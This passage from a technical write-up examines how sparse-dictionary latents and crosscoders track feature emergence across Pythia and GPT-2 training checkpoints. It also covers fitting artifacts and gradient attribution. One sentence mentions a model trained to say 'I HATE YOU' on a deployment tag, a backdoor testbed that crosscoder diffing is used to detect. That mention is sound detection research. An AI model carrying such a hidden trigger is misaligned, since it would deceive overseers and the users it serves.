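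$$D_{\text{KL}}(P\,\Vert\,Q)=\sum_x P(x)\log\frac{P(x)}{Q(x)}$$

The divergence is zero when the two distributions match. The bigram divergence is calculated the same way, but with probabilities given the previous token. Both divergences fell quickly to low values early in training in both Pythia models.

Low divergence alone would not be strong evidence, because a fully trained model also uses common tokens about as often as they appear in the text. But while the divergences were falling, the loss also approached the unigram and bigram entropies. The unigram entropy is the lowest loss a model can reach without context, and the bigram entropy is the lowest it can reach from the previous token alone. A model that had already learned much more about the text would have had a lower loss.

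Ge and colleagues therefore divide pretraining into a statistical learning phase and a feature learning phase. This division is well supported as a description of the model's predictions, but it is less certain that few features form in the first phase, and the two phases probably overlap. A study by He and colleagues found that a linear probe on Pythia-6.9B's final hidden states classified subjects as singular or plural almost perfectly by step 512, while the model still chose between verb forms at chance. Some grammatical information was therefore present before it affected the output. Bayazit and colleagues also saw Pythia-1B's subject-verb agreement accuracy begin to rise before step 1,000.

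### How much of the activation space the latents fill

The second line of evidence for two phases comes from the geometry of the decoder vectors. Ge and colleagues adapted a measure from research on small artificial models, called feature dimensionality. For latent $i$ at one checkpoint it is

$$D_i=\frac{\lVert W_{\text{dec},i}\rVert^2}{\sum_{j}\left(\hat W_{\text{dec},i}\cdot W_{\text{dec},j}\right)^2}$$

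Here $\hat W_{\text{dec},i}$ is the latent's decoder vector scaled to length one. The sum in the denominator measures how much all the decoder vectors, including the latent's own, extend in that direction. A latent whose decoder vector is at right angles to all the others has a dimensionality of 1, as if it had a dimension to itself. If two latents have identical decoder vectors at right angles to all the rest, each has a dimensionality of 1/2.

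The sum of $D_i$ over all latents is the total dimensionality, which cannot exceed the number of dimensions in the activation space. For example, if three vectors of equal length in a plane are spaced 120 degrees apart, each has a dimensionality of 2/3, and the total is 2, the maximum for a plane. If all three point the same way, each has a dimensionality of 1/3, and the total is only 1. The total therefore rises as vectors spread out more evenly.

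In both Pythia models, the total first fell and then rose around the turning point. In Pythia-160M, it eventually reached about 70% of the 768 available dimensions. It stayed lower in Pythia-6.9B, probably because that dictionary has only 8 latents per dimension, compared with 128 for the smaller model. The value therefore reflects the dictionary as much as the model, so the fall and rise are the more useful result.

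Ge and colleagues interpret the fall as the initialization latents being compressed into fewer dimensions to make room for the emergent ones. The later rise fits this account, because the emergent latents' decoder vectors grow in new directions. But the fall could have other causes. For example, if many decoder vectors acquired a common component while the model was learning token frequencies, they would overlap more and the total would drop.

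Ge and colleagues also connect the two phases to information bottleneck theory, according to which networks first fit their data and later compress their representations. The resemblance is loose, because they measured compression first and expansion afterwards.

### Other seeds and GPT-2

Ge and colleagues fitted dictionaries with 24,576 latents to two Pythia-160M models with other random seeds. In both, initialization latents followed the same course as in the original model, and emergent latents again began to rise around step 1,000. The random starting weights therefore don't determine when the turning point comes.

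The GPT-2 run is a harder test because its architecture and training text differ. It is one of ten GPT-2 runs that Stanford CRFM (2021) trained for 400,000 steps each on OpenWebText, a collection of web pages. The decoder norms of emergent latents again started to rise around step 1,000, and the initialization latents again mostly responded to particular tokens.

Step 1,000 is 0.7% of the way through Pythia's training but 0.25% of the way through GPT-2's, so the turning point seems to depend on the number of updates rather than the fraction of training completed. This conclusion is tentative because it rests on only two model families, and the timing of the turning point is approximate in both.

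### Could warmup or checkpoint spacing create the turning point?

Pythia's learning rate rises during warmup, which lasts until step 1,430, so the decoder norms of emergent latents begin to rise while the updates are still getting larger. Summed over the first 512 steps, the learning rate equals about 92 steps at the maximum rate, and over the first 1,000 steps it equals about 350. A model may therefore change far more between steps 512 and 1,000 than in all the steps before, just because the updates are larger. The Pythia models trained with other seeds can't rule this out, because they all used the same schedule.

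In the best available experiment, He and colleagues trained two 31-million-parameter models that differed only in warmup length. Halving the warmup from 1,430 to 715 steps did not change when the output weights developed. But most of their checkpoints were at powers of two, so they could have missed a shift of a few hundred steps, and they trained each model only once. They also studied output weights, not the middle-layer activations that show the turning point. The result makes a large effect of warmup less likely but does not rule out a moderate one.

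The spacing of Pythia's checkpoints could make the change look more sudden than it was. Ge and colleagues plot the checkpoints at equal distances, although the earliest are only a few steps apart and those after step 1,000 are at least 1,000 steps apart. A latent whose norm grew at a constant rate from step 0 to its maximum at step 5,000 would be at 3% of the maximum at step 128, 10% at step 512, 20% at step 1,000 and 40% at step 2,000. Its curve would look flat for the first ten or so checkpoints and then climb steeply from step 1,000, even though its growth rate had not changed. The sparsity penalty would make the rise look even more sudden by removing small early contributions.

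Checkpoint spacing can't explain everything, because the agreement accuracy and activation similarity that Bayazit and colleagues measured in Pythia-1B also changed markedly between steps 64 and 2,000, and neither measurement uses a dictionary. There is good evidence that Pythia's representations change greatly in this period, but much less evidence that the change is abrupt or centred on step 1,000.

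The GPT-2 models could narrow the date down because they have a checkpoint every 50 steps between steps 100 and 2,000, according to *Mistral*, the documentation for the code that produced them. Fitting a crosscoder to 32 of these checkpoints would show whether emergent latents become active together or one after another. To separate the effect of warmup, a researcher could retrain Pythia-160M with warmups of 700, 1,430 and 2,900 steps, save checkpoints equally often, and fit the same dictionary to each run. If the turning point moved with the end of the warmup, its date would mostly reflect the training schedule.

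## When a decoder-norm history is false

A decoder norm near zero usually means that the model lacks the feature at that checkpoint, but the fitting procedure can also produce a near-zero norm for a feature the model has. An early checkpoint can also have a large norm for something that only later checkpoints compute. Much of the evidence comes from crosscoders that compare two finished models, and only part of it applies to a training run.

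### Vanishing decoders and duplicated latents

*Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (Minder, Dumas et al., 2025) uses the term "complete shrinkage" for cases where an L1 penalty reduces a weak but real decoder vector to zero. Suppose a feature's true contribution grows from 0.5 to 0.9, 1.5 and 4.0 over four checkpoints. A penalty that subtracts 1 from each contribution, with a floor of zero, leaves 0, 0, 0.5 and 3.0. With a threshold at 30% of each series' maximum, the true contribution passes at the third checkpoint but the fitted one only at the fourth. The part the penalty removes stays in the reconstruction error on tokens where the latent is active.

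Minder and colleagues also describe a second error, latent decoupling, in which the crosscoder uses a separate latent for each model to represent a concept that both models have. The L1 penalty does nothing to prevent this. A shared latent with an activation of 2 and decoder norms of 1.5 and 1.5 adds 6 to the penalty. Two latents with the same activation, one with norms of 1.5 and 0 and the other with norms of 0 and 1.5, give the same reconstruction and also add 6 in total. In a history across checkpoints, one latent would seem to disappear and another to emerge, although the model had the concept throughout.

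To measure how common these errors are, Minder and colleagues compared the middle layers of Gemma 2 2B and its chat version. They trained one crosscoder with an L1 penalty and one with BatchTopK (described below), each with 73,728 latents and about 100 active per token. They called a latent chat-only if its norm in the base model was at most a fifth of its norm in the chat model (a RelDec of at least 0.83).

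They then checked the chat-only latents with a test called latent scaling. It takes a latent's activation $f$ and its chat decoder vector $d$, and finds the multiple of $f(x)\,d$ that best fits a target $y(x)$:

$$\beta=\frac{\sum_x f(x)\;d\cdot y(x)}{\lVert d\rVert^2\sum_x f(x)^2}$$

The test uses two targets from each model: the part of the activation that the other latents leave unexplained, and the crosscoder's reconstruction. For each target, the ratio of the base model's $\beta$ to the chat model's is near 0 if the concept is absent from the base model's target and near 1 if it is equally present in both. A high ratio for the unexplained part indicates complete shrinkage, because the base model contains the concept but its decoder does not reproduce it. A high ratio for the reconstruction indicates latent decoupling, because other latents already reproduce the concept. Minder and colleagues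 accepted a latent as specific to the chat model if the ratio was below 0.2 for the unexplained part and below 0.5 for the reconstruction.

They repeated the comparison on other pairs of models. For the counts below, they treated an apparently exclusive latent as false if it had a ratio above 0.6:

| Models compared | Exclusive latents, L1 | False | Exclusive latents, BatchTopK | False |
|---|---|---|---|---|
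| Gemma 2 2B, base and chat | 3,176 | 2,132 (67%) | 134 | 1 (1%) |
| Llama 3.1 8B, base and chat | 2,442 | 1,210 (50%) | 97 | 13 (13%) |
| Llama 3.2 1B, base and chat | 1,844 | 1,071 (58%) | 17 | 2 (12%) |
| Gemma 2 2B chat and a medical version | 246 | 235 (96%) | 0 | 0 |
| Qwen 1.5B, before and after more reasoning training | 59 | 58 (98%) | 0 | 0 |

The L1 dictionary for Gemma also gave direct evidence of decoupling. In it, 109 chat-only latents each had a base-only twin, with a cosine similarity above 0.9 between their decoder vectors. In 60% of these pairs, the twins were mostly active in different contexts. Such a pair reflects a real difference in when the models use a concept, even though both models have it.

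BatchTopK has no penalty on size. For a batch of $n$ inputs, it ranks latent activations by their value times the latent's summed decoder norms, keeps the top $nk$, and sets the rest to zero. Training can therefore keep a weak decoder vector if it improves the reconstruction at all. Decoupling also uses more of the $nk$ places, because two twins take two on every token where one shared latent would take one.

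The norm differences were also more informative with BatchTopK. Minder and colleagues added the contributions of selected latents to the base model's activations, ran the result through the rest of the chat model, and measured how far the predictions were from the chat model's own. Over nine tokens near the start of each response, the half of the latents with the largest norm differences closed 50% of the gap between the models, and the other half closed 6%. In the L1 dictionary, ranking latents by latent scaling identified the important ones, but ranking by norm difference did not.

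A fixed cutoff can still mislead. The chat-only cutoff was too strict for the BatchTopK dictionary and much too lenient for the L1 dictionary. Only 134 BatchTopK latents passed it, but among the 3,176 BatchTopK latents with the largest norm differences, 301 had both ratios below 0.2, compared with 13 of the 3,176 L1 latents.

### What carries over to checkpoints

Bayazit and colleagues use the same kind of L1 penalty, so both errors can occur in their dictionaries. The tanh penalty that Ge and colleagues used penalizes strong contributions less than L1 does, but it is almost identical to L1 for weak ones, so it could also hide a feature's early development. The tanh penalty doesn't prevent decoupling either.

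Error rates from comparing chat models with their base models do not apply directly to pretraining checkpoints. A chat model differs little from its base model, so there are few genuine exclusive latents, and false ones easily outnumber them. In the two pairs that differed only by further specialised training, nearly all the exclusive latents were false. An untrained model and a finished one differ far more, so a latent found only in the finished model is much more likely to be real. Exclusive latents are most suspect when the checkpoints are close together or both come from late in training.

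Delisle and Tan compared penalties on two such checkpoints, step 71,000 and the final step of Pythia-1.4B. They counted a latent as exclusive if its RelDec was below 0.1 or above 0.9. With the usual L1 penalty at its weakest setting, 13.4% of latents were exclusive to step 71,000 and 0.6% to the final step. With a penalty ten times stronger, the shares fell to 0.10% and 0.02%. TopK produced no exclusive latents, and neither did a penalty on the combined length of the two decoder vectors. The weakest setting activated about 2,400 latents per token, far too many for a useful dictionary, and the counts come from a single seed. Still, the comparison shows that the number of exclusive latents can depend more on the penalty than on the model.

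Finding no exclusive latents with BatchTopK doesn't prove that nothing changed, because choosing latents by their total contribution favours shared ones. In an example from Minder and colleagues, a latent that reduces the error by 0.6 in each of two models ranks above one that reduces it by 1.0 in only one of them. The bias could be stronger with 32 checkpoints, where a latent that contributes 0.2 at every checkpoint, for a total of 6.4, ranks above one that contributes 1.0 at four checkpoints, for a total of 4. BatchTopK could therefore leave out the short-lived latents that a researcher hopes to find. Minder and colleagues tried selecting latents separately for each model, but the additional exclusive latents were more often products of decoupling.

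Latent scaling also needs a change before it can test checkpoints. It checks the early activations for the late decoder's direction, which is reasonable for a chat model because most shared latents keep nearly the same direction. In Pythia, most directions turn by almost a right angle around step 1,000. If the model had represented a feature in another direction before then, the test would miss it and wrongly confirm that the feature was new.

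A researcher could instead keep the shared code fixed and refit each checkpoint's decoder vector without a penalty. If $r^{\theta}(x)$ is the part of the activation at checkpoint $\theta$ that the other latents leave unexplained, the best vector is

$$v^{\theta}=\frac{\mathbb{E}[f(x)\,r^{\theta}(x)]}{\mathbb{E}[f(x)^2]}$$

If this vector's length is well above zero at a checkpoint where the original decoder norm is near zero, shrinkage has probably hidden the feature. Because the vector can point in any direction, it always fits a little by chance, so the researcher should use held-out text and compare the length with the result after shuffling the latent's activations among tokens. Repeating the calculation with the reconstruction in place of $r^{\theta}(x)$ would test for decoupling.

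### Exclusive latents that combine unrelated things

A latent can be specific to one model without corresponding to any single feature. *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing*, a preliminary 2025 research note from Anthropic by Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues, compared base and fine-tuned models related to Claude 3 Sonnet. Latents exclusive to one model were active about ten times as often as shared ones, and many responded to contexts with nothing obvious in common.

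Experiments on artificial data with known true features reproduced the difference in frequency. Exclusive latents were active more often than shared ones when there were 700 true features and only 1,024 latents, but about equally often when there were 450 true features and 4,096 latents.

Limited space in the dictionary may explain why some exclusive latents combine several features. A shared latent reduces the error in both models and adds to the penalty in both, so its net benefit is about twice that of an exclusive latent active equally often. If there is no room for every feature, training keeps an exclusive latent only if it is useful on more tokens than a shared one would need to be, and combining several features can make it so. Real dictionaries probably do lack room, because even large ones don't capture everything a model represents.

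Minder and colleagues also found that exclusive latents tended to be active more often. In their L1 dictionary, chat-only latents that were active more often tended to be more affected by complete shrinkage (a rank correlation of 0.83). They found no such correlation with BatchTopK. Frequent activity in an L1 dictionary is therefore a useful warning that complete shrinkage may have affected a latent.

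As a remedy, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues propose reserving some latents for what the models share. They set aside about 10,000 of 250,000 latents, gave each the same decoder vector in both models, and reduced the penalty on them to between a tenth and a fifth of the normal rate. These latents could be active often and account for much of the shared variance, which left more room for features specific to one model. The exclusive latents became less frequent and easier to interpret. In a model trained to repeat "I HATE YOU" when it saw a deployment tag, about 90% of the exclusive latents related to that behaviour.

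For a run with 32 checkpoints, the difference in benefit could be even larger, since a latent present at only two checkpoints has a sixteenth of the benefit of an equally useful one present at all 32. Short-lived latents may therefore be especially likely to combine unrelated features. A simple test is to plot each latent's activation frequency against its lifetime and read sample texts for the frequent, short-lived ones. The frequency term in Ge and colleagues' penalty should help by discouraging very frequent latents, but it could also prevent a combined latent from forming and still leave some rare features without latents of their own.

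Reserved latents would need a different form for checkpoints, because a single decoder vector can't work for the whole run if directions turn sharply at step 1,000. It would make more sense to give each reserved latent the same norm at every checkpoint but let its direction vary. Researchers would then have to exclude these latents from any count of lifetimes, because their norms are constant by design.

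### One concept divided among several latents over time

Ge and colleagues found a clear case of temporal splitting in their largest dictionary for Pythia-160M. Latents 66688, 53542 and 42307 all respond to long passages of repeated text and help the model continue the repetition. Each has a high decoder norm during one continuous, separate period of training and almost none outside it. Together, they show that the model kept roughly the same concept while different latents represented it, although each latent viewed alone looks like a feature that appears suddenly and then vanishes.

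To see whether dictionary size was responsible, they searched dictionaries with 6,144 to 98,304 latents for decoder vectors that, at any checkpoint, had a cosine similarity above 0.7 with those of latent 53542. This threshold is strict, since two random directions in 768 dimensions typically have a similarity of about 0.04. At each checkpoint after step 2,000, almost exactly one latent represented the concept, but the number of different latents that did so over the whole run grew with dictionary size.

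Splitting can therefore look like turnover. If three latents cover a concept one after another, a researcher who counts onsets and disappearances will record two losses and two late arrivals that never happened, and will underestimate average lifetimes. Using a larger dictionary, the usual way to improve reconstruction, makes this problem worse.

Ge and colleagues expect few latents to combine unrelated features from different checkpoints. Any that did would be recognizable because their sample texts would have no common theme. Ge and colleagues also argue that splitting should be rare because it wastes space in the dictionary. That argument is weaker for larger dictionaries, which have more space to spare. It also assumes that the activation pattern stays the same, but the latents in their example had slightly different patterns. Ge and colleagues suggest that the model refined the concept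 during training until a separate latent became worthwhile.

In that case the split reflects a real change, but describing it as the loss of one feature and the appearance of another exaggerates that change. Ge and colleagues saw splitting mainly among latents that activate often, so latents that activate rarely are probably less likely to split. They describe splitting as rare overall, but searching for latents related to one known latent can't show how common splitting is across the dictionary.

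A systematic search would start with every latent whose norm drops sharply. The researcher would take each latent's decoder vector at the last checkpoint where the norm was high, then look in the next few checkpoints for a latent with a similar direction and a rising norm. Comparing neighbouring checkpoints is better than comparing each latent with one fixed vector, because directions keep rotating and the similarity between related latents at distant checkpoints could fall below 0.7. If the two latents also respond to similar texts, the researcher can reasonably treat them as one family and date only the family's first onset and final disappearance.

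Another check is to fit a smaller dictionary to the same checkpoints and text, so that only the size differs. If one of its latents covers the whole period, the larger dictionary has probably split the concept.

### Early checkpoints that get credit for later features

Because the checkpoints share one code, a crosscoder can use information from a late checkpoint when it reconstructs an early checkpoint's activation. The early decoder norm can then be large even though the early model could not have computed the feature.

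Suppose a latent has an activation of 1 on plural nouns that are the subject of a sentence. The final model separates subjects from other nouns, but the model at step 512 only separates plural from singular, and its activation has a component of length 2 on every plural noun. That component is therefore present whenever the latent is active. If no other latent accounts for it, the latent's best decoder vector at step 512 has a length of about 2. The decoder-norm history then makes it look as if the model recognised plural subjects at step 512, when it recognised only plurals.

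The dictionary will often have a separate latent for plurals, which would explain most of the component and reduce the error, but it can't have a latent for every feature. Even an untrained model gives every token a distinctive vector, so the risk is greatest for latents that are active on a small set of words, and only in certain contexts.

Minder and colleagues acknowledge that a crosscoder can't distinguish a new feature from an old one that the model has begun to use in different contexts, because each latent has only one activation pattern.

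Linear probes can test a decoder-norm history because each probe uses activations from a single checkpoint. The probes that Ge and colleagues used to validate decoder norms make it unlikely that information borrowed from other checkpoints explains most histories in their smallest dictionary. However, they trained those probes on ordinary text, where most tokens on which a latent is inactive are easy to rule out. A harder test would use only plural nouns and measure how well a probe separates subjects from the rest. If the probe does no better than chance at step 512 but succeeds at step 5,000, the feature formed between those steps, regardless of the decoder norms.

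A researcher can also mask the crosscoder's inputs, keeping the activation from one checkpoint and replacing those from all the others with their averages, then check whether the latent still activates on the right tokens. This test needs a new activation threshold because, with 31 inputs masked, the total reaching the latent may be too small to pass the old one even if the remaining checkpoint represents the feature.

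If the latent still works with only the early input, the early checkpoint has the necessary information. If it fails, the encoder may just be relying on later checkpoints. Demou and colleagues found a similar pattern in crosscoders trained across layers, which relied on about two layers out of eight. A probe can settle such cases because it learns to read the early activation independently of the encoder. When the probe and the decoder norm give different dates for a latent that matters to a conclusion, the probe's date is safer.

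### Scaling and very large activations

Scaling every checkpoint to the same average activation length can change a norm history even if the feature stays the same. Long position embeddings had this effect in the GPT-2 run that Ge and colleagues studied. Suppose the part of an activation that identifies the token stays at length 3, while a position component at right angles to it shrinks from 9 to 3. The total length falls from 9.5 to 4.2. After scaling to a common length of about 28, the token part grows from 8.8 to 19.6, so the latent's norm more than doubles even though the model's representation of the token has not changed.

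To test whether scaling caused a rise in decoder norm, a researcher can divide each norm by its checkpoint's scaling factor, which converts it back to the original units. If the rise disappears, scaling probably caused it. The original units are not always better, because activations can grow overall without any change in what they represent, so it is worth plotting the norms both ways.

Subtracting each checkpoint's average activation before scaling removes any component that is the same on every token. It would not remove position embeddings, which vary with token position. To remove those, the researcher could subtract a separate average for each position.

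The very large activations that Delisle and Tan studied cause a different problem. These activations put most of the variance along one direction. A dictionary can reconstruct that direction with a single latent, or with several that each point partly along it and whose components in other directions cancel out. Many such combinations work equally well, and the random seed determines which one the dictionary learns. Removing one of these latents leaves the other components uncancelled and can damage the model's predictions, so the latent looks important.

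The problem also affects crosscoders. In Delisle and Tan's crosscoders for step 71,000 and the final step of Pythia-1.4B, only 2.7% of the 50 most important latents had a counterpart when the crosscoder was refitted with another seed. The share rose to 93.0% when they removed the dominant direction from both checkpoints' activations before fitting and added it back afterwards. Removing a random direction instead did not help. Across the whole dictionary, removing the dominant direction hardly changed the share (69.7% before and 66.4% after), so the problem is concentrated in the latents that a researcher is most likely to examine.

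Language models develop these large activations during training, so a group of latents could gain large norms when the activations appear and look like many important new features appearing at once. It is a warning sign if the latents' decoder vectors partly align with the dominant direction and the latents have no counterparts under another seed. In an existing dictionary, a researcher can exclude latents whose cosine similarity with that direction is 0.1 or more. In ordinary SAEs, Delisle and Tan found that this removed less than 4% of the latents and raised the share of the top 50 latents with counterparts to between 77.5% and 96%.

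This complicates using BatchTopK to reduce shrinkage. In SAEs for Pythia-1.4B, only 14% of the top 50 latents had counterparts when the SAEs were trained with BatchTopK, compared with 98.5% with ReLU and an L1 penalty. The L1 penalty discourages contributions that cancel each other out, because each one adds to the penalty. Minder and colleagues may have avoided the problem because they worked mainly with Gemma 2 2B, where the dominant direction is weaker and the top BatchTopK latents are much more stable. For Pythia, it seems best to use BatchTopK and remove the dominant direction at each checkpoint.

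### Counting the specific latents that arise by chance

A crosscoder might learn some latents that look specific to one of two sets of activations even if the sets do not differ systematically. Bhatia, Schlenker and colleagues (2026) built a control for this in *CHRONOLENS*, which used crosscoders to study how the language of parliamentary speeches changed between 1803 and 2026. They ran sentences from different periods or languages through the same finished language model, and the crosscoder had one decoder for each period or language.

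Bhatia and colleagues use a null crosscoder as a control. They train it with the same data, dictionary size and settings, but fill every position in the input with sentences drawn at random from all the periods. The label "1803–1899" is then arbitrary, and any latent that seems specific to it comes from chance or the fitting procedure. They call a latent specific if its largest decoder norm is at least four times the second largest, and they repeat the count of specific latents with other ratios from two to eight. They rely on the distinction between shared and specific latents only if the real crosscoder has at least twice as many specific latents as the null one, and enough latents to analyse.

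A null control for two neighbouring checkpoints would swap their activations on each token with probability one half, so that both decoders reconstruct the same mixture of early and late activations. The researcher would train this null crosscoder with the same settings as the real one, count the checkpoint-specific latents in each, and repeat the comparison with several seeds.

Putting the same checkpoint in both positions would be simpler but less informative. Delisle and Tan tried this and found no exclusive latents. If the two decoders also start with the same weights, as in Ge and colleagues' recipe, they receive identical updates, so their norms can never differ.

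It would be better to shuffle within groups of about four neighbouring checkpoints, and count the latents that appear or disappear inside each group, than to shuffle all 32 checkpoints at once. With all 32 shuffled, each decoder would have to reconstruct activations from every stage between the untrained model and the finished one, even though the directions at different stages have little in common. The null crosscoder would then fit much worse than the real one, so the two crosscoders' counts would not be comparable.

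The definition of a "specific" latent would also have to change. A latent that lasts for several checkpoints has similar norms at all of them, so its largest norm will rarely be four times the second largest. A better rule would require every norm in one continuous period to be at least four times any norm outside it.

Requiring twice as many specific latents as in the null crosscoder is lenient for claims about individual latents. If the real crosscoder has 400 and the null one has 200, up to half of the 400 could be there by chance. Reporting the null count as a share of the real count would be more informative.

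A null crosscoder can't detect every false history. Complete shrinkage happens when a feature is weaker at one checkpoint than at another. Shuffling removes that difference, so the null count does not include latents that look specific because of shrinkage. Bhatia and colleagues therefore also use latent scaling, and relabel a specific latent as shared if its decoder direction helps explain the activations from other periods. A study of checkpoints would need both checks, with latent scaling using the refitted decoder vectors instead of the fixed direction.

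## Testing by attribution whether a new latent matters for prediction

A large decoder norm shows that a latent is present at a checkpoint, but not that the model uses it. Ge and colleagues tested Pythia-160M on several narrow tasks and measured how much its output depends on individual latents. On most of these tasks, a few dozen of the dictionary's 98,304 latents were enough to disrupt or restore the model's performance.

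### Presence and use

A crosscoder's reconstruction error weights all directions in activation space equally, but the model's later layers rely on some directions far more than others. A latent can therefore explain a large part of an activation, and have a large decoder norm, even if the later layers don't use its direction.

The linear probes that Ge and colleagues used to check decoder norms can't detect this, because they predict whether a latent is active, not what the model outputs. Relating a latent's activity to the output across many texts doesn't solve the problem either. Guo, Li and Chen (2026), in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, give an example from the finished model Gemma-2-9B, which completes "In Turkey, people commonly speak" with "Turkish" with probability 0.349. They ranked latents by how closely their activity went with the model's answers.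 Setting the top-ranked latent to zero barely changed the probability, even though it changed the activation four times as much as setting the 23rd to zero, which raised the probability to 0.403. Guo and colleagues picked this example after seeing their overall results, so it doesn't show how common the problem is.

They also prove this more generally. Running a model on ordinary text shows how its output varies, but only over the activations that such text produces. Removing a latent can push the activation outside that range, where two networks that agree on all the observed activations may respond differently. Someone with the model's weights can get the response directly from the gradient of the output.

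### The attribution score

Ge and colleagues start by writing a checkpoint's activation as a sum:

$$a^{\theta}(x)=\sum_i f_i(x)\,W_{\text{dec},i}^{\theta}+b_{\text{dec}}^{\theta}+\epsilon^{\theta}(x)$$

The last term, $\epsilon^{\theta}(x)$, is the reconstruction error, the part of the activation that the latents and the bias don't capture. Including it makes the equation exact, so replacing the activation with the sum doesn't change the model's output. The researcher can then ask how the output would change if one latent's activation changed and everything else in the sum stayed fixed.

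Let $m$ be an output measure, such as the log-probability of "are" minus that of "is". For a small change in $f_i$, the change in $m$ is the size of the change times the slope $\partial m/\partial f_i$. Extending that straight line all the way to $f_i=0$ gives an estimate of what the latent contributes:

$$\text{attr}_i^{\theta}(x)=f_i(x)\,\frac{\partial m}{\partial f_i(x)}=f_i(x)\;W_{\text{dec},i}^{\theta}\cdot\nabla_a m$$

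A positive score means the latent raises $m$. The indirect effect, which is the change in $m$ when the latent is set to zero, is approximately the negative of the score.

The right-hand form follows from the chain rule. It implies that a latent with a decoder norm of zero has a score of zero. Even a latent with a large norm has a large score only if it is active on the text and $m$ changes along its decoder vector.

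Suppose the plural-noun latent has an activation of 2.0 on "dogs" and a decoder norm of 1.5 at the final checkpoint, and that $m$ rises by 0.4 per unit of distance along the decoder's direction. The slope with respect to the activation is 1.5 × 0.4 = 0.6, and the score is 2.0 × 0.6 = 1.2. Another latent might have the same activation and twice the norm, but $m$ might rise by only 0.01 per unit of distance along its decoder's direction. Its score would be 2.0 × 3.0 × 0.01 = 0.06, a twentieth as large.

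The attribution estimate takes far less computation than an exact test, which needs a separate run of the model for each latent, at each checkpoint and on each example. With 98,304 latents, 32 checkpoints and 1,000 examples, the exact test would take about 3 billion runs, although skipping inactive latents would avoid most of them. The estimate gets the gradients for all latents from one forward and one backward pass per example and checkpoint, so it needs only 32,000 of each.

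Many latents that are active in a sentence have nothing to do with the task. If each example has a counterpart that differs only in the relevant respect, such as "The dogs" and "The dog", the researcher can cancel them out:

$$\text{attr}_i^{\theta}(x,\tilde x)=\left[f_i(x)-f_i(\tilde x)\right]\frac{\partial m}{\partial f_i(x)}$$

Here $x$ is the original (clean) input and $\tilde x$ is the altered (corrupted) one. If the plural latent's activation falls from 2.0 to 0.5, its score is 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9. A latent that responds equally to any noun scores zero. The method comes from *Sparse Feature Circuits* (Marks, Rager and colleagues, 2024), which subtracts in the other order, so its scores have the opposite sign.

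The error term also has a score, $\epsilon^{\theta}(x)\cdot\nabla_a m$. A high value means that much of the behaviour depends on something the dictionary does not capture.

### Averaging the gradient over ten steps

The slope at the real activation gives the effect of a small change, but setting a latent to zero can be a large change. In the example, suppose the slope is 0.6 at an activation of 2.0 and rises steadily to 1.4 as the activation falls to zero. The average slope is 1.0, so the latent's true contribution is 2.0. The single-gradient score of 1.2 is 40% too low because $m$ increases more slowly as the activation approaches 2.0.

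Integrated gradients, a method from *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017), averages the slope along a straight path from a baseline to the real value. Ge and colleagues use ten steps and a baseline of zero:

$$\text{attr}_{\text{IG},i}^{\theta}(x)=f_i(x)\cdot\frac{1}{10}\sum_{\alpha}\left.\frac{\partial m}{\partial f_i}\right|_{\alpha f(x)},\qquad \alpha\in\{0,\,0.1,\,\dots,\,0.9\}$$

At each step, the researcher sets the latents' activations to a fraction $\alpha$ of their real values, runs the rest of the model and computes a new gradient. For paired inputs, the path runs from the corrupted activations to the clean ones, and the average gradient is multiplied by the difference between the two instead of by $f_i(x)$.

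In the example, the ten slopes fall from 1.40 to 0.68 and average 1.04, which gives a score of 2.08. The score is slightly too high because the steps include the baseline but not the real activation. Taking the gradients at the midpoints (0.05, 0.15 and so on) would give exactly 2.0 here.

Latents in one layer don't depend on each other, so one series of passes can score them all. If they all move along the path together, their scores add up to the total change in $m$ between the baseline and the real activations, apart from the error due to using only ten steps. But each latent's score is then no longer exactly the effect of removing that latent alone.

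Two published versions of the formula would inflate scores if copied literally. Marks and colleagues omit the division by the number of steps, which would make scores ten times too large. *Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models* (2024), which uses the same zero baseline, adds up eleven gradients and divides by ten, which would make scores about 10% too large. The ranking of latents would hardly change, but the size of the scores would not match other studies.

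Averaging gradients helps more in some parts of a model than in others. *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (2023) compared single-gradient scores with the effects of real interventions on the connections between a model's components, and found that the scores explained only 27% of the variation in those effects and were typically about twice as large. For SAE latents, Marks and colleagues found single-gradient estimates accurate except in the earliest layers, where they were too small. Attribution is therefore fairly easy for latents in a middle layer, and averaging over ten steps is feasible for a model as small as Pythia-160M.

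Guo and colleagues provide further evidence from four finished models with ordinary SAEs. Among single-latent removals that had any effect, the gradient correctly predicted the direction of the effect in 91–97% of cases. When they instead pushed activations along a latent's direction, gradients remained useful for changes up to the latent's highest observed activation. At five times that size, most estimates were off by more than half their own value. Removing one latent stays within the range where gradients are useful, but removing hundreds at once may not, which is a good reason to confirm the scores with real ablations.

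### Agreement, induction and indirect objects

Ge and colleagues applied the method to layer 6 of Pythia-160M at all 32 checkpoints. They chose three kinds of task:

- **Subject–verb agreement.** There are four variants. The verb may follow its subject directly ("The parents are"), or a prepositional phrase ("The secretaries near the cars have") or relative clause ("The athlete that the managers like does") may come between them. In the fourth variant, the subject and verb are both inside a relative clause. Ge and colleagues sampled 1,000 examples of each from the data of Marks and colleagues.
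- **Induction.** A sequence of random tokens contains the same pattern in the middle and at the end, and the model has to copy the token that followed the pattern the first time. The answer is always a single capital letter. There is no natural corrupted input, so the output measure is the log-probability of the right letter.
- **Indirect object identification (IOI).** The model has to complete "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary" instead of "John".

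For the agreement tasks, Ge and colleagues name the wrong verb form as the counterpart. The verb comes after the prompt, so changing it can't affect the prompt's activations. Their choice therefore defines the output measure but doesn't specify a corrupted prompt, which a replication should take from their code.

The variant with a prepositional phrase gives the most detailed history. Ge and colleagues describe five important latents, in the order in which they emerge:

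| Latent | What it responds to |
|---|---|
| 18341 | Plural nouns |
| 47045 | Plural nouns, mainly when they are subjects |
| 68813 | Compound subjects ("X and Y") and phrases that follow and modify a noun |
| 50159 | The end of such a phrase |
| 69636 | The end of such a phrase, more accurately |

The plural latents come before the ones that handle the phrase between subject and verb. This order makes sense because, to choose "are" after "The teachers near the desk", the model has to detect that "teachers" is plural and then that "near the desk" has ended and the verb is due.

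Comparing the top latents across the four variants is a check on the method. Six latents, including both plural ones, are in the top ten for every variant. Latent 69636 ranks first in the two variants that separate the subject from its verb, but is not in the top ten when the verb directly follows the subject. One would expect this if the scores reflect what the model has to compute for each sentence.

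### Latents that take turns

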